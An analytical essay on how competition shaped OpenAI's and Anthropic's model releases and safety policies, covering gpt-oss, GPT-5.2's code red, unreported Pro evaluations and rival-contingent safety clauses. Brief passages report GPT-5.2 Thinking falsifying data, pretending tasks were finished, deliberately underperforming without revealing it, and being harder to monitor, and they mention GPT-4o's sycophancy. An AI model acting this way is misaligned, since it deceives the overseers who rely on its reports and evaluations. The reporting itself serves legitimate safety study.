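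On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release a new open-weight reasoning model in "the coming months". The same day, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote about what it would take for "U.S.-led democratic AI to prevail over CCP-led authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

*Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports more ordinary reasons from people in the industry for releasing an open model. A bank might not want its customers' data to leave its own computers, and a manufacturer might want AI in machines with no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to sell them, while Meta had become the leading Western supplier of open models with Llama. Altman mocked Meta in a post about the new model, promising not to do "anything silly" like restricting services with more than 700 million monthly users, as Meta's licence does.

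OpenAI had also thought of using an open model against competitors long before R1. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to the board in October 2022, made public in Musk's lawsuit against him. Altman wanted to release a small open model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", meaning the start-up Stability AI. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. R1 probably helped turn this idea into a product, since OpenAI went from treating an open model as a low priority to publicly promising one in two months, but Meta and potential customers gave it reasons too.

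### Two postponements

In the March announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, Altman promised more safety work than for other models "given that we know this model will be modified post-release". OpenAI can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, or stop them from training away its safeguards. It could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because that model ran on its own servers. The difference would have been a reason for more testing even without Chinese competition.

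OpenAI attributed the first delay to research rather than safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that the company had planned to release the model by the end of June. On 10 June Altman said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time.

OpenAI announced the second delay on Friday 11 July, days before the planned launch. Altman wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal" but warned that "this one can't be deprecated" (retired).

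On the same day, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that was good at coding and cheap to use. Willison (2025) lists eight more Chinese open-weight models released between 21 and 31 July, six from Alibaba's Qwen team and two from Zhipu. Willison thought it had become "undeniable" that month that the best open-weight models were Chinese.

If OpenAI had launched in the week of 14 July as planned, its model would have come out before all of these except Kimi K2. Waiting therefore had a commercial cost, whereas holding back the GPT-4o update in April would not have.

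On 5 August OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger as nearly equal to its o4-mini on core reasoning tests and able to run on a single high-end chip. The smaller could run on a good laptop. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) quotes Altman's hope that the world would build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

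OpenAI's policy staff made a similar argument in that day's newsletter, *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), but spent more of it asking for court and government action to stop Google from stifling competition in AI. OpenAI was worried about an American competitor even on the day it presented a product as America's answer to China.

### The worst-case test

Developers often test whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, but a refusal is weak evidence of how the model will behave after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained a model themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

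OpenAI first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused one. The company then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It trained the biology version on specialist questions and taught it to search the web more effectively, and it trained the hacking version on 264 security exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

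The researchers wanted to know whether the model could reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help. They compared it with OpenAI's o3 because the company had already judged o3 to be below that level.

The extra training improved the model considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3 on three of the four internal biology tests and only one point above o3 on the fourth, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version trained for hacking was hardly better than the original. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

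OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also describes an outside review by METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the method, and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It declined to use a more elaborate way of getting good answers from the model in every test, because it expected little improvement. A determined attacker might get somewhat more out of the model than OpenAI did, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited.

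OpenAI ran the kind of fine-tuning test on gpt-oss that it had reportedly skipped for other recent models, and it published the model card and the paper promptly. Its safety work on gpt-oss was not a lapse by any of the measures that apply to deep research or GPT-4.1.

### Chinese models as the measure of risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The answer depends on what other companies have released, because a new model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk, as opposed to the absolute risk of the model by itself.

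At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's model. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained, worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, so OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

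The delay therefore made gpt-oss look safer to release without making it any less capable. Willison's list dates the large Qwen thinking model to 25 July, after OpenAI's originally planned launch. In mid-July, OpenAI would have had to compare gpt-oss mostly with DeepSeek's model, which was weaker in SecureBio's tests, and perhaps with Kimi K2 after a hurried evaluation. By August, other companies had made more dangerous knowledge publicly available, so gpt-oss seemed to add less to it.

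Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese models, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. On the new troubleshooting test, however, gpt-oss beat all three Chinese models even before the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological risk.

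OpenAI's rules allowed the release of gpt-oss regardless of what Chinese models could do, because the company had already found that the model was below High, a judgment about absolute risk. The comparison with other open models was a further check, and a sensible one for a release OpenAI could never take back. But Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this kind of comparison more weight than in previous OpenAI releases, and that their results contributed to the decision to release.

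A standard based on competitors' models gets easier to meet each time a competitor releases a better one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually raise dangerous abilities to High through small steps. Each company could truthfully say that it had added almost nothing. American models could affect the standard in the same way as Chinese ones, and Llama might have been the baseline in an earlier year. In July 2025 the relevant models were Chinese, so competition with China affected how OpenAI judged risk, even though it didn't shorten the testing.

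OpenAI was less willing to make comparisons that might have hurt sales. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that, at the press briefing, the company declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek or Qwen on general ability and left that to others. The model card included the Chinese models' results on questions about biological threats, but not their results in mathematics.

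### Whether doubts about quality caused the delay

Some observers suspected that OpenAI delayed the model out of embarrassment rather than caution. Willison wondered whether it was waiting until its model was clearly better than the Chinese ones. Phillips took the July delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese companies. Phillips's article, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Gizmodo reported an unconfirmed rumour that staff had found a major technical problem just before launch. Yuchen Jin, who spread that rumour on X, did not believe Kimi K2 was the reason for the delay.

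Doubts about the model's quality are a good explanation for the June delay, since Altman more or less said that the researchers wanted to improve the model. They are a weaker explanation for the July delay, which he announced on the day Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI would have had only hours to try Kimi K2 and change its plans, unless it already knew how good Kimi K2 was.

The paper on worst-case risks contains better evidence. SecureBio finished its analysis before Moonshot released Kimi K2, and the researchers ran all their tests on a nearly final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to the finished model's. OpenAI therefore seems to have had something close to the August model when it announced the delay, and it probably did not spend July rebuilding the model to beat Kimi K2. It could still have fixed a smaller fault that it never disclosed.

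OpenAI also did at least some of the safety testing that Altman said it needed. It can't have tested Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking much before they came out, so it must have done that testing during the delay. This doesn't prove that testing was the reason for the delay, because a company waiting for another reason may use the time to run more tests. But OpenAI had a separate reason to worry about biological risk that month. On 17 July it published the system card for ChatGPT agent, a product it treated as High in biology, and its staff must have been assessing that product around the time Altman postponed gpt-oss. Safety is the more convincing explanation for the July postponement, though OpenAI has not published the dates of its tests or any internal messages about the decision.

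OpenAI did the extra testing because it had decided to release the weights, and competition from DeepSeek was one reason for that decision. R1 may therefore have pushed OpenAI towards a riskier kind of release, and OpenAI then took more precautions because of the risk. This does not mean that Chinese competition made OpenAI more careful.

OpenAI could also be patient because gpt-oss was a sideline. Its income came from ChatGPT and from models it kept on its own servers, and journalists expected the much more important GPT-5 within days of the August release. OpenAI would not commit to a schedule for further open models. Its strongest competitors in open weights were Chinese, but it had far more to lose in the market for closed models, where its main competitors were American. A year later, OpenAI and Google both offered open-weight models but still kept their most capable systems for services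 they controlled, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

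## OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3 and the release of GPT-5.2

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, mainly in response to Google's Gemini 3, and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Ten days later, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2. This is the clearest case from 2025 of a competitor changing what an American developer did. There is much less evidence that the pressure weakened OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI published a safety report on launch day. The report left out the strongest version, GPT-5.2 Pro, but the company had begun leaving out Pro versions before Google released Gemini 3.

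### Gemini 3 and the memo

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November and added it to its search engine and many other products the same day. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Altman had warned staff of "rough vibes" the week before the code red. ChatGPT still had more users, with over 800 million a week. But the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and visits to ChatGPT fell in November, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. Most of Gemini's growth therefore came before Gemini 3, and OpenAI had been on "code orange" since October.

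OpenAI has not published the memo, but several news organisations have described it. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and told staff to delay advertising and autonomous agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) adds shopping agents and Pulse, a daily news digest, to the list. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that the video generator Sora was also to stop for eight weeks. None of these accounts lists safety work among the delayed projects.

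The journalists named only American competitors. Goldman mentioned Google first, then Anthropic and Meta, and The Verge named Google and Anthropic. No Chinese company appears in these accounts as a reason for the December memo.

Altman's memo is better evidence than the one Sergey Brin sent to Google's Gemini team in February. Brin urged people to work harder, whereas Altman postponed work on advertising and online shopping, which Kahn and colleagues describe as major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. A company is unlikely to delay that revenue just to create a sense of urgency.

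Altman later played the episode down. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in mid-December, he called code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do" and said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than OpenAI had feared. He had reason to reassure investors, but OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also said there had been earlier code reds, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

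Altman told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, that OpenAI had declared an earlier code red over DeepSeek at the start of the year. So the company responded to R1 with an internal order as well as Altman's public promise to bring releases forward. A Chinese competitor could evidently trigger the same procedure as an American one, though much less is publicly known about what the DeepSeek code red changed. Kahn and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude had prompted another earlier code red.

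American competitors continued to shape OpenAI's priorities after the code red. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, by August 2026 the company had begun winding down Sora and moving resources to its coding agent, Codex, because Anthropic had pulled ahead.

### Whether OpenAI moved the launch forward

A few days after the memo, The Verge's *OpenAI 'code red' response to Google* (2025) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but was now aiming for 9 December because of pressure from competitors. The Verge warned that the date could slip, and OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

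On launch day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn pointed out that the model must therefore have been complete before Altman declared the code red.

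Simo and The Verge could both be right. According to Goldman, Altman promised in his memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, so he had probably settled on the date before he declared the code red. But Gemini 3 had been out for thirteen days by then, long enough to have changed the plan.

OpenAI executives also denied more broadly that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. They told reporters that the company had worked on the model for months and always has several in development. This explains why OpenAI had a model to release, but not why it chose 11 December over a date closer to Christmas.

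The Verge's anonymous sources predicted the launch to within two days, so they probably knew the schedule. Altman's public forecast of o3-mini's release date, made before R1 came out, supported OpenAI's account of that launch, but OpenAI had no similar evidence for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 arrived less than a month after GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-5.1 had come about three months after GPT-5. Competition probably did move the date, but not by much, since OpenAI gained less than three weeks even if "later in December" meant New Year's Eve.

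GPT-5.2's release date fits the memo better than its design does. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be better for everyday users, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents the model as a tool for "professional knowledge work". In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz described it as no fun to talk to and did not expect it to solve the problems behind the code red. In January 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing by putting coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

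Anthropic was strong in coding and with business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI disputes these figures. Anthropic may therefore have influenced what OpenAI built, while Google may have influenced when OpenAI released it.

### What staff wanted more time for

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 so that they could improve it, according to Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. If so, managers put speed ahead of quality. But Bellan describes a request for time to improve the model, not for the additional safety tests that OpenAI's testers had wanted in April. "Improve" could include safety, but the disappointing writing would have been reason enough to ask for a delay.

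Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said GPT-5.2 was better on "pretty much every dimension of safety", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She was promoting a product, but OpenAI published a safety report the same day, so outsiders could partly check her claim.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two versions of GPT-5.2, Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which reasons first. OpenAI treated Thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, as it had for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although it had no definitive proof that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Both versions improved on tests about suicide, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had done badly.

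Two outside organisations also tested GPT-5.2 Thinking. The security company Irregular found that it solved 83 percent of challenges that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, and 73 percent of those that involved avoiding detection. Apollo Research tested the model for scheming and judged it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. But the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task when the test gave it a goal that rewarded doing so.

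OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. Grading errors explained part of the difference, but OpenAI also found a real decline in some cases involving illicit activity, which it had not fixed and said it would investigate for future updates. Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, so OpenAI added separate safeguards in ChatGPT.

These faults are the most plausible harm to safety from an early launch, since two more weeks might have been enough to correct them. But OpenAI found them, published them and judged them minor enough to release the model, and might have made the same judgment later in the month. The company doesn't say how long its tests took, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier date shortened them. It would have done so only if OpenAI had planned to keep testing in the remaining weeks of December.

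In April 2026 OpenAI added a section on whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and in some tests it deliberately underperformed without revealing this in its written reasoning. Customers would have benefited from knowing this in December. However, OpenAI probably hadn't skipped these tests at launch, because the methods come from papers that appeared in December 2025 and in 2026.

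OpenAI had promised an "adult mode" for December but put it off until early 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults. The delay shows that OpenAI did not set aside every precaution during the code red, though this feature had little to do with catching up with Gemini 3.

### The missing reports for the Pro models

OpenAI released a third version, GPT-5.2 Pro, on the same day, for customers who wanted the best answers to difficult problems. The safety report has no results for it. Mahajan and a co-author, both outside researchers, discovered this by accident, as they recount in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art).

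The researchers meant to run a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed unusually high scores. On questions about scientific figures, Pro did about as well without tools as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. The researchers looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs and found none. They estimate that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Pro was the best model available for biology work that could also help an attacker.

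The same thing happened on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a safety report and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. OpenAI did publish Pro's scores on tests of ability, including 89.3 percent on a test of finding information on the web, compared with 85.9 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0 percent for Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author guessed that OpenAI had not tested Pro internally as thoroughly as Thinking, and said they would bet "significant money" on it. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro could cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would still apply.

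After readers objected, the researchers corrected their post. They acknowledged that OpenAI's practice went back at least to o3-pro, which preceded GPT-5, and that others had already complained about it. They also wrote that Pro was probably not a separate model. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI describes Pro as the Thinking model with "parallel test time compute", which means the system makes several attempts at a problem at once and uses them to produce a better answer.

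OpenAI did not reply in the discussion under the post, but one commenter explained what seems to be the company's reasoning. By that reasoning, if the underlying model is safe to release, running it several times and choosing the best answer must also be safe, because the original tests should already account for what a determined user could get out of it. OpenAI's tests partly do this. In the hacking exercises, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking sixteen attempts at each challenge and measured how often a group of attempts included a success.

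OpenAI had not relied on that argument for GPT-5. It ran its biology tests on the Pro version, explaining that parallel computing can raise scores and that GPT-5 Thinking was near the High threshold. Four months later it described the GPT-5.2 models as still "on the cusp" of that threshold, but published no biology results for Pro. By its reasoning for GPT-5, OpenAI should have tested GPT-5.2 Pro and reported the results. It may have run the tests privately, but it disclosed less about GPT-5.2 Pro than about GPT-5 Pro, which is a small lapse.

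OpenAI can't have started this practice because of Gemini 3, since o3-pro came out months earlier, and it continued the practice in March 2026, when the code red should have been over. Lack of time is also a poor explanation. On 18 December, during the code red, OpenAI published a safety report addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version adapted for programming that was much better at cybersecurity. If OpenAI had been too busy to write about Pro, it would probably have skipped Codex too. It seems to decide whether to publish a report based on whether it has changed the model itself, regardless of how much better the product performs. Competition may have made that rule attractive, but OpenAI could adopt a stricter one without slowing its releases much, since it would mostly need to run existing tests on one more version.

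### The return to user feedback

For safety, the most worrying part of the memo is Altman's request to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April. Schechner and colleagues report that using these signals had greatly increased daily use, an increase that one person who had worked on GPT-4o called "a 'wow' bump". They also report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the method.

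Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Training a model to win such votes could encourage flattery in the same way as the one-click ratings. Flattery is a serious danger for some users. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to her death.

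The link between competition from an American rival and a risky decision is unusually direct in this case. Under pressure from Google, OpenAI's chief executive privately told staff to make more use of a method that had already caused harm. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, argued that people who favored growth were increasingly winning arguments inside OpenAI.

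But the instruction came too late to affect GPT-5.2 much, because customers had already been testing the model for weeks. GPT-5.2 also scored better than GPT-5.1 on emotional reliance. User ratings can be useful if OpenAI gives enough weight to other signals and acts on its testers' warnings, as it promised to do after April. The memo would have led to a lapse if it had made a later model more sycophantic, or if managers had again released a model over their testers' objections, but no one has published evidence of either.

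## Safety policies and proposed limits that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both depend partly on what their competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax a safeguard if another developer releases a dangerous system without a comparable safeguard. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. The wording of these conditions doesn't mention China, and competition from American companies alone could free either company to loosen its precautions. By late 2026, both companies wanted limits that would also apply to their competitors. In an economic model from November 2026, common limits reduce the danger far more than one company's restraint, but the model leaves out foreign developers.

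### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, is the company's policy on catastrophic risks. It replaced the ratings OpenAI had given o3-mini and deep research with two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

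Section 4.3 makes an exception to those promises when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a system could make the world so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less good. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

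In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, OpenAI mentions only systems that a competitor has released. The policy also covers systems that a competitor has built but not released, which OpenAI would find much harder to confirm.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. Its conditions do restrict OpenAI. A competitor merely being faster doesn't trigger it, and OpenAI would have to announce that it was weakening its safeguards, so it could expect bad publicity. But the condition about overall risk is easy to meet once a competitor has released a system without safeguards, because OpenAI can then argue, as it did for gpt-oss, that its own system adds little risk to what already exists.

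Section 4.3 does not mention the other developer's nationality. DeepSeek's open-weight models, which had weak protections, could have triggered it. So could Grok 4, which the American company xAI released with weak safeguards three months after OpenAI published the policy. It is unclear whether either company's models had High capability by OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the exception in 2025. It would have had to say so if it had. After Grok 4 came out, it still applied its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It didn't need the exception for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below the High threshold.

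Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under section 4.2, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to senior management. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and how well they seem to have protected it. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this factor changes a decision, so a careless release by xAI or DeepSeek could lower the standard for an OpenAI model without anyone outside the company knowing.

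The exception probably still applied a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer policy has a simpler release rule. OpenAI says it doesn't release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, and the passage makes no allowance for what competitors do. OpenAI still has a lot of say over what counts as acceptable because it designed the risk levels itself.

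Critics also objected to parts of the 2025 revision that had nothing to do with competitors. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay with" that change. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High safeguards "super vague". This vagueness may matter more than the exception in section 4.3, since a company with a vague standard can lower its protection without invoking an exception.

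When OpenAI explained the revision, it mentioned that a growing number of companies were building frontier models, but it named no particular rival or country. It also said it needed more automated tests because it was releasing models more often, which it attributed to advances in reasoning models.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

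This is a looser condition than OpenAI's. Under section 4.3, OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if a competitor has been careless, whereas even a very careful competitor could release Anthropic from its promise by catching up. Anthropic's condition also depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't easily check. And the sentence doesn't define a significant lead or specify which companies Anthropic has to be ahead of.

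Anthropic's market position suggests that American rivals mattered most. In early 2026 OpenAI and Google both had models that matched or beat Anthropic's best on some tests, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead over either, even without Chinese competitors. Chinese progress would have affected the promise only if Anthropic had been well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

That inference relies on released models, and Anthropic may have been thinking of unreleased ones, or of China as well. Axios says American developers face pressure both from one another and from rivalry between countries, "particularly the U.S. and China".

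### Whether one company should wait when others don't

Both rules rest on the argument that one company's restraint may not make anyone safer if a competitor releases a similar model anyway. The danger may even be greater if a less careful competitor wins the cautious company's customers.

Anthropic had a similar experience soon after its revision, when it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of freedom. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the department's hands, because another American company agreed to supply it. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's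 download charts in the following days, so restraint may do a company less harm than its managers fear.

The main objection is that each company can cite a rival's weaker safeguards to justify loosening its own. Suppose three developers block nearly all dangerous questions about pathogens and a fourth blocks hardly any. If all three had OpenAI's exception, including its promise to stay "more protective", each could keep that promise while loosening its filters until they were only slightly better than the fourth company's, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

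A condition like Anthropic's can fail to delay a dangerous model even if nobody is careless. Suppose three equally advanced companies each promise to delay such a model if they have a significant lead. None has a lead, so none has to wait, and each can truthfully cite the other two as the reason.

Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had only themselves to blame for the race. He said they had stalled regulation for years, and that things might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He thought Anthropic's change was the most striking because the company had talked the most about safety. His criticism is fair to the companies as a group, but a single company that wanted such a law could still have been outnumbered by competitors that opposed it.

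A rule that depends on competitors can also make a company more cautious. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a much older promise from OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the project was safety-conscious enough.

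### Proposals for common limits

During 2026, people at the American developers increasingly asked for limits on all developers. In July, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the wording quoted by SmarterX. They evidently did not expect American companies to manage this alone.

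At least one insider described the race as domestic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, publicly explained his resignation by saying he didn't want to contribute to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to set common limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on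 average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would have to become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before building a model beyond a limit. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, although this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

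On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost", so one company can evidently pause on its own for a while. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

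Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that loss was a good basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that improves a model without affecting loss.

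Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports Kaplan's doubts. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models. If the same is true of closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan's three objections are about measurement, not China. OpenAI gives national rivalry more attention. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman treat it as separate from commercial competition and write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI had also named commercial and national competition together in another statement, which called for an international organisation to coordinate AI developers. China is therefore at least an implied difficulty for OpenAI. But Altman and Brockman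 want shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones, a problem that can arise between two American companies.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. It expects these figures to shift if developers coordinate their pace. It seems to accept that it works differently now than it would if its competitors had agreed to slow down.

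American antitrust law is another obstacle to an agreement. Felstead explains that if competitors agree to pause development, regulators might treat the pause as an illegal restriction of output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop companies from cooperating on safety. Congress or the regulators could remove this obstacle without consulting China.

### A model of racing companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much difference a common limit would make. He imagines three identical developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.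 If all three use half their computing power to improve capability, the period lasts 18 months.

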